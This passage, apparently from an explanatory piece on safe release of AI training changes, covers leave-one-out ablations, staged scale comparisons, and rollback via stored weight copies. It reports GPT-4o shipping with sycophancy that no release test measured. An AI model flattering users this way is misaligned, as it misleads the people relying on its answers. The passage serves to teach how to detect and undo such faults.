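Adding tests also doesn't guarantee that they measure the right thing. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the GPT-4o release. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the other results looked good. Anthropic similarly warns that methods from its own automated search may have harmed capabilities that nobody measured. Owners therefore need to be willing to delay a release when experienced testers have doubts that they can't yet put into numbers.

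**Removing one change at a time.** If an update contains ten changes, the owners can train one model with all ten and ten more that each leave out a different one. At the smaller size, this takes 11 units. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs and about ten times as many units as training the full-size model.

Starting from the complete update matters because adding changes one at a time can miss a fault. In the German experiment, adding either dataset by itself had no effect, but removing either one from the mixture would have made the behaviour disappear. Removing changes one at a time can also miss a fault. If two changes each cause it independently, it remains until the owners remove both.

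**Staged increases in scale.** The owners can compare the old and new code at several sizes before committing to a full run. One run of each version at a thirtieth, a tenth and a third of the final parameters and data uses about 24 units of compute in total, nearly all of it at the largest of these sizes. Tuning both versions at each size would take more compute, but without tuning, the comparison may only show which version had the better settings.

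A speedup that shrinks at every stage is a good reason to stop, and a steady one is encouraging but doesn't rule out a problem at full size. For an optimizer, the stages should also vary the amount of data per parameter, because a fixed ratio could miss a reversal like the one between Muon and AdamW.

OpenAI reduced some of the GPT-4o problem within hours by changing the model's standing instructions, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version for all users. It could do so because it still had a working older model. To undo a change to training, the owners also need the old code, the data and regular copies of the weights. With AdamW and 32-bit numbers, a copy that allows training to resume takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Storing it costs much less than training the model again.

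Restoring a copy also throws away all the training done since the team saved it. If a fault entered at the start of pretraining and nobody noticed until the end, restoring a copy from before the fault could waste the full 100 units. The owners may also have used the faulty model to write code or data for its successor. They can find and remove that material only if their records show which model wrote it.
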